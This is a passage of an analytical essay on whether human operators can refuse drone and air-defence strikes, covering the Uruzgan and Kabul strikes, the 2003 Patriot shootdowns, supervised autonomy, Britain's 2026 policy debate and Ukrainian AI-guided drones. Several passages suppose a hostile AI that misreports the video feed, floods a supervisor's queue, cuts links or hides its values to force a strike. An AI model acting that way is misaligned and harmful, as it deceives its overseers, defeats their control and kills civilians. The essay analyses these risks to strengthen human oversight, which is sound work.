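General Kenneth McKenzie, who then headed Central Command, said both that the strike was not rushed and that his forces had lacked the luxury of time. The two statements are easier to reconcile if you consider the time the team had to assess the car separately from the time it had to assess the courtyard. The team fired when it did partly because the car was stationary, which was supposed to reduce the risk to civilians, but the driver had parked in the courtyard of his family's home.

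The strike cell reported two adult men at the scene. Later reviews of the footage found partly hidden figures moving in the courtyard. *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, by Kaufman and Liebermann, reports evidence of children two minutes before launch, which only roughly fits the official timeline. Major General Chris Donahue, the ground force commander, could have withheld approval, and the pilot could have held fire. On the earlier estimate, the sensor operator could have moved the laser for roughly another 22 seconds, if there was a safe place to aim it.

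The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributes the civilian casualties to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and finds no violation of law. It recommends procedures against confirmation bias and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike. One useful procedure would be to restart the civilian check whenever a target moves to a new location. But a commander facing what looked like a car bomb 3 km from a crowded airport might reasonably have been reluctant to wait for another check.

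People with hours of video and working controls persuaded one another to carry out the strikes. Nothing in these accounts suggests that software chose either target, so automation bias doesn't explain the strikes.

### An AI system in the feed or the orders

Suppose an AI system whose goal was the Uruzgan strike had replaced the analysts in Florida. Without altering the video, it could leave out the children, report a few more possible rifles and describe the westward turn as an attack, all of which would fit what the crew already expected.

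Independence and accurate information would fail first, because the crew's second opinion would come from a system working toward the strike. Extra time would then help little and might do harm, since the AI could keep adding to its misleading account. Extra observers wouldn't help much either if they relied on the same reports.

The controls might still work perfectly. Suppose that, without interference, the operator learns of a good reason to refuse with probability 0.7, acts on it in time with probability 0.9, and succeeds in stopping the strike with probability 0.95. The refusal works

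0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 60%

of the time. If the AI cuts the first probability to 0.05, the result is about 4%. Making the other two probabilities perfect would raise it only to 5%, because a hand on the control is useful only to someone who has a reason to move it.

An AI that can influence only the orders has more difficulty deceiving the pilot. An FPV pilot sent to attack a "command vehicle" may see a school bus and turn away. But if the order is to attack a real tank for an illegitimate purpose, the video will match the order, and the pilot's only protection is to check the order with its supposed author through a separate channel.

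The controls fail if the AI gains access to the link. An MQ-9 pilot's joystick sends data to a computer, which sends it through a network to another computer on the aircraft. Software anywhere along the way could discard the command and show the crew a false picture of the aircraft obeying it. An operator flying a drone by fibre-optic cable can cut the cable, which should stop the attack unless the drone can finish it alone.

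### Flying from anywhere

Ukraine wants its operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country, mainly to keep them safe. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. In April 2026, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that pilots in protected places such as Kyiv and Lviv, or abroad, could control interceptor drones. According to *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* (Pakhnyuk, 2026), one manufacturer reported a flight controlled from 2,000 km away.

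Pilots are also starting to fly attack drones over satellite links. Five members of Ukraine's 425th assault regiment built a remote-control system from a reprogrammed Wi-Fi router, their own server software and a Starlink connection. InternetUA's *Вбивати ворога на відстані* (2026) reports that the regiment claims more than a hundred successful combat missions, some of them deliveries. Starlink's satellites orbit at roughly 550 km, far below geostationary ones, so these pilots may have less delay than an MQ-9 crew. But the server and internet connection give an attacker more places to intervene than a cable running straight from pilot to drone.

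A pilot who isn't in danger can wait for a better look, but this helps less when someone else is in danger. In both Uruzgan and Kabul, remote crews believed troops on the ground were about to come under attack, and the crews' own safety didn't make the decision feel less urgent.

Because pilots work remotely, commanders may also be tempted to give each one more to do. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system for cargo drones that fly themselves along computed routes. One operator switches between them with a click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. This is a sensible way to deliver supplies, and one battalion using it doubled its deliveries within a month. If commanders used it for attacks, the pilot would take control knowing little about what had happened near the target.

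Remote control also makes a pilot who refuses easier to replace. Near the front, a commander can only replace the pilot with another crew within range. If any pilot in the force can take over any drone from anywhere in the country, it matters even more that a refusal stays attached to the target.

Remote operators lose direct sight of the target, but the effect of that loss is easy to misjudge. In Uruzgan, the ground commander was in the same district as the vehicles and couldn't see them, while analysts in Florida spotted children. Yet the helicopter crews, from close up, noticed coloured clothing that no one had reported from hours of drone video. Local knowledge wasn't always reliable either. The passengers were Hazaras, members of a minority the Taliban had persecuted, travelling together in the dark for safety, but Afghan troops told the Americans that vehicles moving at night in that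 area were bringing Taliban reinforcements.

Additional observers are probably the greatest benefit of distance, although the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* points out that they can slow a decision when troops are in danger. The Florida analysts could only type messages to a crew that was free to ignore them. The analysts would have been far more useful with a direct line to the ground commander and the right to pause a strike.

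## Supervised autonomy against the five conditions

When a drone crew stops working, its strike usually stops too. Under supervised autonomy, the strike goes ahead if the crew does nothing.

### From detection to override

The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, can work this way. In automatic mode, an engagement has four steps:

1. *Detection.* The radar picks up an object and follows it as a "track".
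2. *Classification.* The computer compares the track's speed, height and course with stored profiles of aircraft and missiles. It can also send a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, a check called identification friend or foe (IFF).
3. *Engagement queue.* The computer ranks hostile tracks by how much time is left to hit each one.
4. *Override.* The system launches when a track's turn comes, unless the crew stops it. Under US air defence doctrine, an order to "hold fire" includes destroying missiles already in flight, while "cease fire" only prevents new launches.

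A system that needs approval for each shot waits after the third step until somebody agrees. If nobody answers, it doesn't fire.

A briefing by POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, cites an estimate that 89 countries have automatic air defences. Britain operates one called Phalanx.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, days into the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a nearby Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired in self-defence, killing both airmen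 in the Tornado.

The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, much longer than the ten seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation gives. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course. But waiting would have meant risking their own lives, and nothing on the screen gave them reason to doubt the classification.

The board traced much of the problem to decisions made before that minute began. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, when they could have covered only the threat from Iraq. The crew had trained on generic threats but not on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed with no warning to the airmen.

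Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre reconstructs the event in *Army of None* (2018). By then, the Army had stopped Patriots from firing automatically at anti-radiation missiles but still let them do so against ballistic missiles. The battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile, and the commander ordered the launchers from "standby" to "ready". The system immediately fired two interceptors.

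According to Scharre, the missile track was false and was probably created by interference from another Patriot radar. The interceptors' own sensors then found the F/A-18. In press reports of Central Command's inquiry, the Patriot instead misidentified the jet itself as a missile.

People fired at the Tornado because of a label they had little means of checking. At Karbala, if Scharre is right, nobody made a separate decision to fire, because readying the launchers had the same effect as an order to shoot. The last abort point before launch was therefore the order to ready them, which sounds like a preparation.

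In a 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones. The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also judged that the Patriots had destroyed at least eight of the nine missiles, which is the main argument for letting them fire automatically.

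### Ukraine's Octopus interceptor

The Octopus is a small Ukrainian drone that destroys long-range attack drones such as the Shahed. The Cipher Brief says it needs no approval for each intercept. Public descriptions emphasise its automatic final approach and leave it unclear whether a person still launches each drone. If a person does, the Octopus is closer to autonomous terminal engagement than the Patriot is.

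The time available is also very different. A Shahed flies at roughly 180 km an hour, so one detected 20 km away takes nearly seven minutes to arrive. That is plenty of time to ask a person about a single drone, so the case for not asking depends on how many arrive together.

The risk to people depends on what else flies low and slowly at night. Ukraine also hunts Shaheds with helicopters and light propeller aircraft, which can fly at similar speeds over the same areas. A rule that allowed interceptors to attack anything low and slow would also allow attacks on these aircraft, much as the Tornado fit the Patriot's broad criteria. Adding a size limit would better protect their crews, as long as sensors can measure size reliably.

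### A measure of the supervisor's influence

A supervisor can have a working override and still make almost no difference to what the system does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure that difference. It uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an outcome that happens with probability *p*, entropy is

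*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. Let *Z* be whether the system fires, and *Y* everything the automation has detected, inferred and chosen. The human's share of responsibility is then

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

which is the share of the uncertainty about firing that remains once you know what the automation did. It is 0 if the automation's output always settles the matter and 1 if that output tells you nothing about whether the system will fire.

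Suppose the software marks 20 of every 100 tracks for firing, and one of the 20 is a friendly aircraft. A careful supervisor aborts that one and lets the other 19 go ahead. The system fires at 19% of tracks, so the score is

0.2 × *H*(0.05) / *H*(0.19) ≈ 0.057 / 0.701 ≈ 0.08.

| Supervisor | Score | Wrongful shots stopped | Rightful shots stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 | None | None |
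| Aborts only the wrongful shot | 0.08 | All | None |
| Tosses a coin for each shot | 0.43 | Half | Half |

The supervisor who always agrees scores zero even though the override works. But the coin-tosser scores five times as high as the careful supervisor, because the measure counts every change to the outcome, good or bad. A supervisor whose machine never made a mistake could also score zero and still be able to stop a wrongful shot. A low score is a reason to find out why the supervisor changes so few outcomes, but it doesn't show that they could not refuse.

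The model is more useful for showing when a supervisor can contribute. Douer and Meyer calculated scores for a perfectly rational person who knows how good the automation is. When the automation's sensitivity (*d*′) was more than double the person's, the score fell below 0.2, and at more than triple it was close to zero. People contributed most when they had their own source of information or were better at telling targets from non-targets. The score also rose when the person and the machine weighed mistakes very differently. A rational supervisor then relies less on even a much better machine, so an AI seeking control would benefit from hiding its values.

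Approving shots differs most from vetoing them when the supervisor is late or cut off. Their conclusion that the difference may matter less than people think therefore doesn't hold for air defence under pressure. They based it on finding that the two can produce the same score, but their model leaves out time, as they acknowledge, and assumes that the supervisor always makes a choice.

Douer and Meyer tested the model in *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021). In two laboratory experiments, people classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the influence people had and the responsibility they felt. The main exception was that people who were bad at the task relied too little on a system much better than they were. Since participants made each classification themselves, the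 experiments can't show how well the model predicts the influence of someone who only has to let a machine proceed.

### The five conditions

Accurate information is usually the condition that supervised autonomy meets least well. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw only a symbol showing the machine's conclusion, with no picture of the aircraft. Extra time would have helped them only because the aircraft was about to turn, which would have changed its classification. In a large raid, the supervisor must also divide attention among many tracks, which lowers the number of engagements one person can oversee.

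Supervised autonomy seems to do much better on authority and a working means to abort. A Patriot crew can hold fire without persuading anyone else, and may be able to destroy an interceptor after launch. But the risk of being wrong discourages them, since holding fire against a real missile could kill them and the people they are defending.

A supervisor has little independence if the display, the classification and the override all run through the same computer. IFF gave the Patriot crew something separate to check, but a missing reply is good evidence of an enemy only if friendly transponders nearly always work. Variety is also limited, because every battery running the same classification criteria would have labelled the Tornado the same way, and crews trained on the same course would probably have trusted the label.

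All of these weaknesses matter more because silence counts as consent. Suppose the supervisor is attentive, in time and connected on 80% of occasions, and on those occasions recognises 90% of wrongful shots. If each shot needs approval, a wrongful one goes ahead only when the supervisor is available and makes a mistake:

0.8 × 0.1 = 8%.

If the system fires unless stopped, a wrongful shot goes ahead unless the supervisor is available and gets it right:

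1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%.

The person and the equipment are the same in both cases. If the supervisor's availability drops to 50%, the first figure falls to 5% and the second rises to 55%. A lost link, a late warning or a distracted supervisor always makes a system that fires by default more likely to take the wrongful shot.

This is the right arrangement if the incoming object is a real missile, because the same lapses would otherwise leave people undefended. But it also makes a wrongful strike much easier for a system that is trying to cause one. The system only needs to keep a supervisor from acting for long enough, whereas if a person had to approve the strike, it would have to persuade or deceive them, or forge the approval. It could flood the queue with real but unimportant tracks or briefly cut the link, and an investigation might then find only an overloaded operator and a dropped connection.

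### How supervision wears away skill

Supervisors learn to recognise a bad engagement partly by running engagements themselves, and automation gives them few chances to do so. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An operator who only monitors a process gradually loses the skill to control it, but has to take over when something goes wrong and the job is hardest. The first supervisors may do well because they once did the work by hand, but their successors may never have done it.

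Airline pilots provide some evidence. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. Supervising an air defence system depends mainly on mental skills of this kind.

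A more recent study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, looked at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI before and after the introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If the AI was responsible, doctors lost some of their skill within months.

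John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the US Army, argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that drills are no substitute for a deep understanding of the system. Regular practice without the automation should help, but it has to take place in simulators or on quiet sectors, since a commander can't switch off a city's defences for practice.

### The British debate of 2026

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2023, the defence minister James Cartlidge told Parliament that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them (Anews, *UK minister*, 2023). *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, reports that the defence ministry began reviewing its rules in February 2026 because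 they were outdated.

The argument became public in late May, when armed forces minister Al Carns spoke at a drone forum in Riga. He said humans should normally supervise military operations, but Britain needed to be able to remove them in some circumstances because its adversaries might not accept the same limits. He added that some British missiles already identify and strike targets with little human involvement in parts of the process, according to Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that officials were considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets.

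Carns told the Financial Times that his position didn't contradict government policy. He may be right, because "context-appropriate" never clearly meant that a person had to choose each target. *Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls the wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as a person's ability to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which rests on trust in how the system will perform. "Context-appropriate" control could mean either, but only direct control lets an operator refuse a particular strike.

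David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has also moved towards the ministry's side. In 2014, a commission he led doubted whether autonomous weapons could distinguish civilians from combatants. He told The Guardian in 2026 that AI can now weigh whether a target is lawful and correctly identified and whether a strike is likely to kill civilians, and that designers should build in these checks. He still wants some form of human control. The checks could prevent many mistakes, but they are part of the system and would fail along with it if its data were wrong or its aims were hostile.

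Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, warns that less human involvement would strain the legal frameworks for responsibility, predictability and protecting civilians. Other critics of the ministry's wider plans expect that faster decisions will kill more civilians, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*, which reports that 26 companies won four-year contracts in January under a targeting programme called Asgard. Overton (2026) adds in *Autonomous military targeting* that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. This may be the most serious objection for supervisors, who can't learn which engagements they should have stopped if nobody records the mistakes.

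An enemy that accepts fewer limits is a good reason to respond quickly to what it launches, but a much weaker reason to let machines choose fixed targets on the ground, because strikes on those can usually wait. In the reported remarks, Carns doesn't specify which circumstances he had in mind, so it is hard to tell how much autonomy he wants to allow.

Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a plan to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons by 2027, could extend the problem well beyond air defence. Its leaders want it to work "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries", according to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* by RUSI, a London defence think tank, and British supervisors would have to keep up. RUSI recommends testing the web at realistic scale and balancing assurance with speed. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing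 and points to Britain's dependence on American technology. A British override is less independent if another country supplies and updates the software it runs on.

The formal policy seems unchanged so far. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that after the November agreement in Geneva, defence minister Luke Pollard again promised context-appropriate human involvement.

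### Limits, lapses and false targets

Strict limits on area and time reduce how often a supervisor has to catch a mistake. Suppose two friendly aircraft an hour cross a defended zone, and the system independently misclassifies each with probability 1 in 1,000. If it may fire automatically for a 30-day month, about 1,440 aircraft cross, and the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is

1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴⁰ ≈ 76%,

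assuming nobody intervenes. If it may do so only during a one-hour raid, the chance is about 0.2%. Excluding the routes that friendly aircraft use to reach their bases might have saved the Tornado. These limits also constrain a hostile system, provided that it can't edit them or declare the raid that activates them.

A system could also stop by default when supervision lapses. Some trains have devices that apply the brakes if the driver fails to respond to a regular signal. Similarly, a weapon could hold fire when its supervisor stops responding or the link drops. The US directive on autonomous weapons is a partial precedent, since it requires a weapon that can't meet its operator's intentions to seek further input or stop. Stopping by default seems clearly right for attacks on ground targets, but in air defence it would let an enemy disarm the system by jamming the link. A compromise would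 be to let the system keep firing only at objects on a ballistic path towards a defended site, though the false track that Scharre describes at Karbala might have met even that test.

The signal also has to require some thought. The US delegation in Geneva said, in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, that someone who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises little, if any, judgement. Tapping a key every 30 seconds could become just as automatic. Asking the supervisor which track is nearest to a civilian air route would test whether they are following the situation, but it would also take up attention during an attack.

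Trials with false targets can test whether a supervisor would notice a wrongful engagement, but they need many cases. If a supervisor misses 10% of wrongful engagements, the chance of catching 29 in a row is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. A perfect score on 29 independent trials is therefore fairly strong evidence of a miss rate below 10%. Equally strong evidence of a miss rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a miss.

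A false target is also more dangerous in a system that fires by default, because a supervisor who misses it could allow a real missile launch. The testers would have to disconnect the launchers and have another battery cover the area, without telling the crew or the targeting software that a trial was under way. The trials should include false tracks that look perfect on the main display and that only a second source can expose. If alert supervisors keep missing those tracks, they need that second source, because more practice with the same display won't help.

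## Autonomous terminal engagement against the five conditions

The supervisor of an air defence battery can intervene as long as the system is running. In autonomous terminal engagement, the operator acts first and the weapon then completes the attack, sometimes after losing its link to the operator.

### From lock to impact

An attack with a small drone of this kind usually has four steps:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by video, as with any FPV drone.
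2. The pilot marks the target on the screen.
3. A computer on the drone "locks" on. It looks for the marked object in each new camera frame and steers to keep it in the centre.
4. The drone flies into the target. While the link holds, the pilot can still cancel the lock or steer away. If the link fails, the computer carries on.

Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets and Offering the Tech*, puts this last phase at the final several hundred metres.

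A simple tracker doesn't need to identify what it is following, so it will follow a bus as readily as a tank. More advanced software also recognises types of target. It compares the camera's images with preloaded examples, according to Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. A drone with this software can look for a target after losing contact with its operator. In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. By June 2026, according to Semafor, drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming cut off their operators.

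### Why jamming drives the design

Jamming is most effective near the target, where the drone is low and close to the enemy's transmitters. In 2024, an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A drone that can complete its attack without an operator needs its control link only until it locks on to the target. Trench Art dates large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

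Most figures on scale come from Ukraine's defence ministry, which is a party to the war and promotes the technology. Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026) reports that the ministry counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that the monthly count rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October. These totals also include drones that pilots steer all the way to the target.

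Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports that the ministry and Brave1, a government defence-technology programme, also say AI-guided strikes rose tenfold during 2026. If this covers the same months as the overall count, the AI-guided share of hits roughly quadrupled, which could mean a rise from 1% to 4% or from 10% to 40%.

These figures leave out misses, so none of them is a hit rate. Brave1's specialists check the videos, which makes it harder to invent a hit. But units earn points to spend on equipment for their hits, and they have no similar reason to record failures.

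A soldier whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and performed poorly against moving vehicles. In the ministry's 2026 trials, each drone had to fly two kilometres and lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away.

Jamming doesn't always make autonomy necessary. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's simpler solution, fibre-optic cable, had proved far more effective than AI. A cable also keeps the abort channel open. But it is much less practical for a drone flying hundreds of kilometres, so the case for autonomy is stronger at long range.

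### Loitering munitions that an operator can call off

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area, finds a target with its sensors and dives into it. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 types that at least 16 states had acquired. Makers advertise most of them as keeping a human in the loop. The operator must authorise each strike, monitors the weapon over a two-way link, and can "wave off" the attack if conditions change.

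The Israeli Harpy attacks air defence radars. Once activated, it can attack without human intervention when its sensors detect a suitable target. An operator can't call it off in this mode, but it is unclear whether anyone has fielded it that way.

Which of the two groups a munition belongs to depends on its link to the operator. If the enemy jams the link to a munition with a wave-off function and the munition carries on, the operator can no longer call it off. An army could therefore buy a weapon with an abort function and lose that function in the conditions where it most wants to use the weapon. Bode and Watts warn that human control over particular targeting decisions may become more nominal than meaningful. They also stress that there is little public information about the quality of control in practice, so the makers' descriptions don't show how often a wave-off would work.

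### How far back the last abort point moves

At 30 metres per second, a drone that locks on from 500 metres away hits its target in 16.7 seconds. If it needs the last 2 seconds to turn aside, the pilot has at most 14.7 seconds after lock-on to refuse the strike, and no time at all if the link fails at lock-on.

The pilot also loses the best view of the target. In the earlier illustration, an FPV pilot could not tell a child from a soldier until the drone was 200 metres away. If the drone loses its link at 500 metres, no human is watching when it gets close enough to tell them apart.

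If the drone never had a link, the last abort point is the launch, or mission planning if the launch is automatic. The earlier this point is, the more can change before impact. Suppose the target area is empty then, and people arrive at random, once an hour on average. The chance that somebody arrives within *t* hours is 1 − e⁻ᵗ.

| Last abort point | Distance left | Time to impact | Chance that somebody arrives |
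|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the drone can no longer turn | 60 m | 2 seconds | 0.06% |
| Lock | 500 m | 17 seconds | 0.5% |
| Launch close to the front | 2 km | 67 seconds | 1.8% |
| Launch from further back | 20 km | 11 minutes | 17% |
| Launch at long range | 200 km | 1 hour 51 minutes | 84% |

An operator can't refuse a strike because of a fact that doesn't exist yet. In the counterfactual test, if the good reason to refuse appears only after the last abort point, the operator has zero chance of knowing it in time. The operator can still forecast, though. A person launching a drone at a bus station two hours away doesn't know who will be there, but can be almost certain that somebody will.

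Forecasts work fairly well for places with regular visitors but poorly for rare events such as surrender. A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target. Nearly 240,000 of the hits Ukraine recorded in 2025 targeted enemy personnel, according to Military Times, and any of those people might have tried to surrender after the drone locked on. Few soldiers surrender then, so a forecast made at launch would almost always support attacking, and the drone would hit any soldier who did surrender.

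### Carry on or break off

When the link fails, a weapon can continue the attack or break it off. Breaking off might mean climbing to regain the signal, flying to an empty area or making the explosive safe.

Breaking off an attack when the link is lost can be a serious military disadvantage. Suppose a drone hits its target 80% of the time if it completes its attack, and jamming cuts the link after lock-on in half of all flights. If the drones carry on, 1,000 launches produce about 800 hits. If they break off, an army needs about 2,000 launches for the same number of hits, and its crews are exposed for longer.

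Suppose too that a good reason to refuse appears after lock in one attack in 100, and that a pilot with a working link stops 60% of those attacks. For about 800 hits, carrying on produces

(5 × 0.4 + 5) × 0.8 = 5.6

wrongful hits, while breaking off produces

10 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 3.2.

The extra 1,000 drones prevent 2.4 wrongful hits. At a notional $500 per drone, preventing one wrongful hit costs about $200,000. In a city, where a late reason to break off might appear in one attack in ten, the cost falls to about $20,000. Over an empty trench line, where such a reason might appear in one attack in 10,000, it rises to about $20 million. These invented figures suggest that the rule should depend on the place, and that breaking off is well worth its cost where civilians live.

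Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the loss of communications the strongest operational case for removing humans from the immediate loop. It adds that the risk of unintended attacks is also highest when communications are lost, because nobody can recall the weapon.

As in air defence, a rule that weapons break off when they lose the link lets an enemy stop attacks by jamming. But if weapons carry on, an AI that is trying to take control and can influence the link only has to wait for a lock and cut the connection, and the operator can no longer stop the strike. A break-off rule prevents this because cutting the link also stops the strike.

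Letting the drone carry on is less dangerous if it may only finish the attack that the pilot began. If it loses sight of the marked vehicle, it should not look for another one. The original 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons similarly barred a semi-autonomous weapon that lost communications from selecting and engaging targets that no authorised operator had selected. One expert told UNN that an operator could guide a drone to an area, and the drone would then search for and identify the target by itself. This would go beyond finishing the pilot's attack, because the operator never sees what the drone will hit. The same expert warned that a drone flying 200 km alone might develop an error and endanger friendly forces or civilians.

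### Two reported attacks without a link

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that his drones had killed Russian soldiers without human direction. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* dates the trial to 2024 and says his company hasn't repeated it. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), which adds the caveat "if true", ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two soldiers reportedly died.

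The claim comes from Kokhanovskyy, who supplied the drones. He believes Ukraine should change its rules, which prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. He says the drones sent back no video, so evidence of the deaths has to come from another source.

Accounts of the link also differ. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes drones cut off from their communications, whereas Kokhanovskyy says there was no connection at all. If he is right, the last chance to abort was at launch. If the link was cut after launch, somebody could perhaps have recalled the drones until then.

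In the second case, which left wreckage, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team, who say that operators sent the drone to this petrol station and that its software was meant to choose the exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

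According to Meduza (2026), a Russian news site that summarises the report, the drones had no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of the roughly six flying together was transmitting. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone selects its own target, because it might be following a preset route. The stronger evidence is an unencrypted computer module, which Ukrainian officials say contained images of the terrain and code showing which objects the drone had been trained to recognise.

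Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers in their photographs were Nvidia products. This establishes what hardware those two drones carried, but the account of what the code did comes from the officials. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

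If the account is right, a navigation error caused the deaths, since the drone crashed before reaching the tanks. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that the victims were running for shelter. A pilot with a live picture might have seen them or avoided the wall.

But whoever chose a petrol station in a city as a target already had a reason to refuse. Ukrainian air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at military recruitment centres and at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks. Moffett, who writes about military AI, argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. A depot that supplies troops can be a lawful target, but a drone that attacks any propane tank cannot take into account who the fuel is for.

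The two cases also show why the law is difficult to apply once a weapon has been launched. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that international law governs human decisions and does not cover weapons like these. That claim seems too strong for Zaporizhzhia, where people reportedly chose both the petrol station and the kind of object to attack. It is more persuasive for a mistake that nobody could have foreseen at launch.

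### Where the conditions hold and where they end

Before launch, planners can have accurate information, such as satellite images, maps and hours of video, and plenty of time to study it. They usually work with less urgency than an air defence crew. However careful they are, the information and time conditions both fail for anything that happens after the last abort point.

The crew's authority and means to refuse also depend on whether the weapon has been launched. A launch requires someone to act, so the crew can refuse by doing nothing, and no enemy can jam that refusal. After launch, a crew without a link cannot abort the strike, even if it has the legal authority to do so.

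Independence is weaker than it appears, because a crew can compare the coordinates with a separate map but can't easily check what the recognition software will treat as a target. The software that controls the drone also draws the box on the pilot's screen, so the box doesn't prove that the drone will hit what is inside it. A second drone would let people see what happened, but they would still need a link to the first drone to prevent the strike.

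One launch decision can also replace many separate ones. If ten pilots each have an independent 30% chance of refusing a wrongful attack, all ten drones go ahead about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If one person with the same chance of refusing launches all ten, they all go ahead 70% of the time. Once in the air, drones with the same software are likely to make the same mistake.

### Building the refusal into the machine

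If no person can reach the weapon, its software might still stop the strike. David Omand, the former GCHQ director, proposed this at the Cheltenham Science Festival on 3 June 2026. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas article adapted from his talk, he says the machine would have to assess whether the target is lawful, how many civilians might die, whether another method would harm fewer people, and whether the attack can wait.

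Omand calls these weighted trade-offs. Commanders would set the weights, and the AI would apply them when there was no time for a human to decide. The weights would be explicit and logged, so investigators could examine them afterwards and hold the commander responsible. He doesn't claim that the machine would be a moral agent. He also thinks that a treaty banning autonomous weapons is unrealistic and that European forces can't reasonably face such weapons without having their own.

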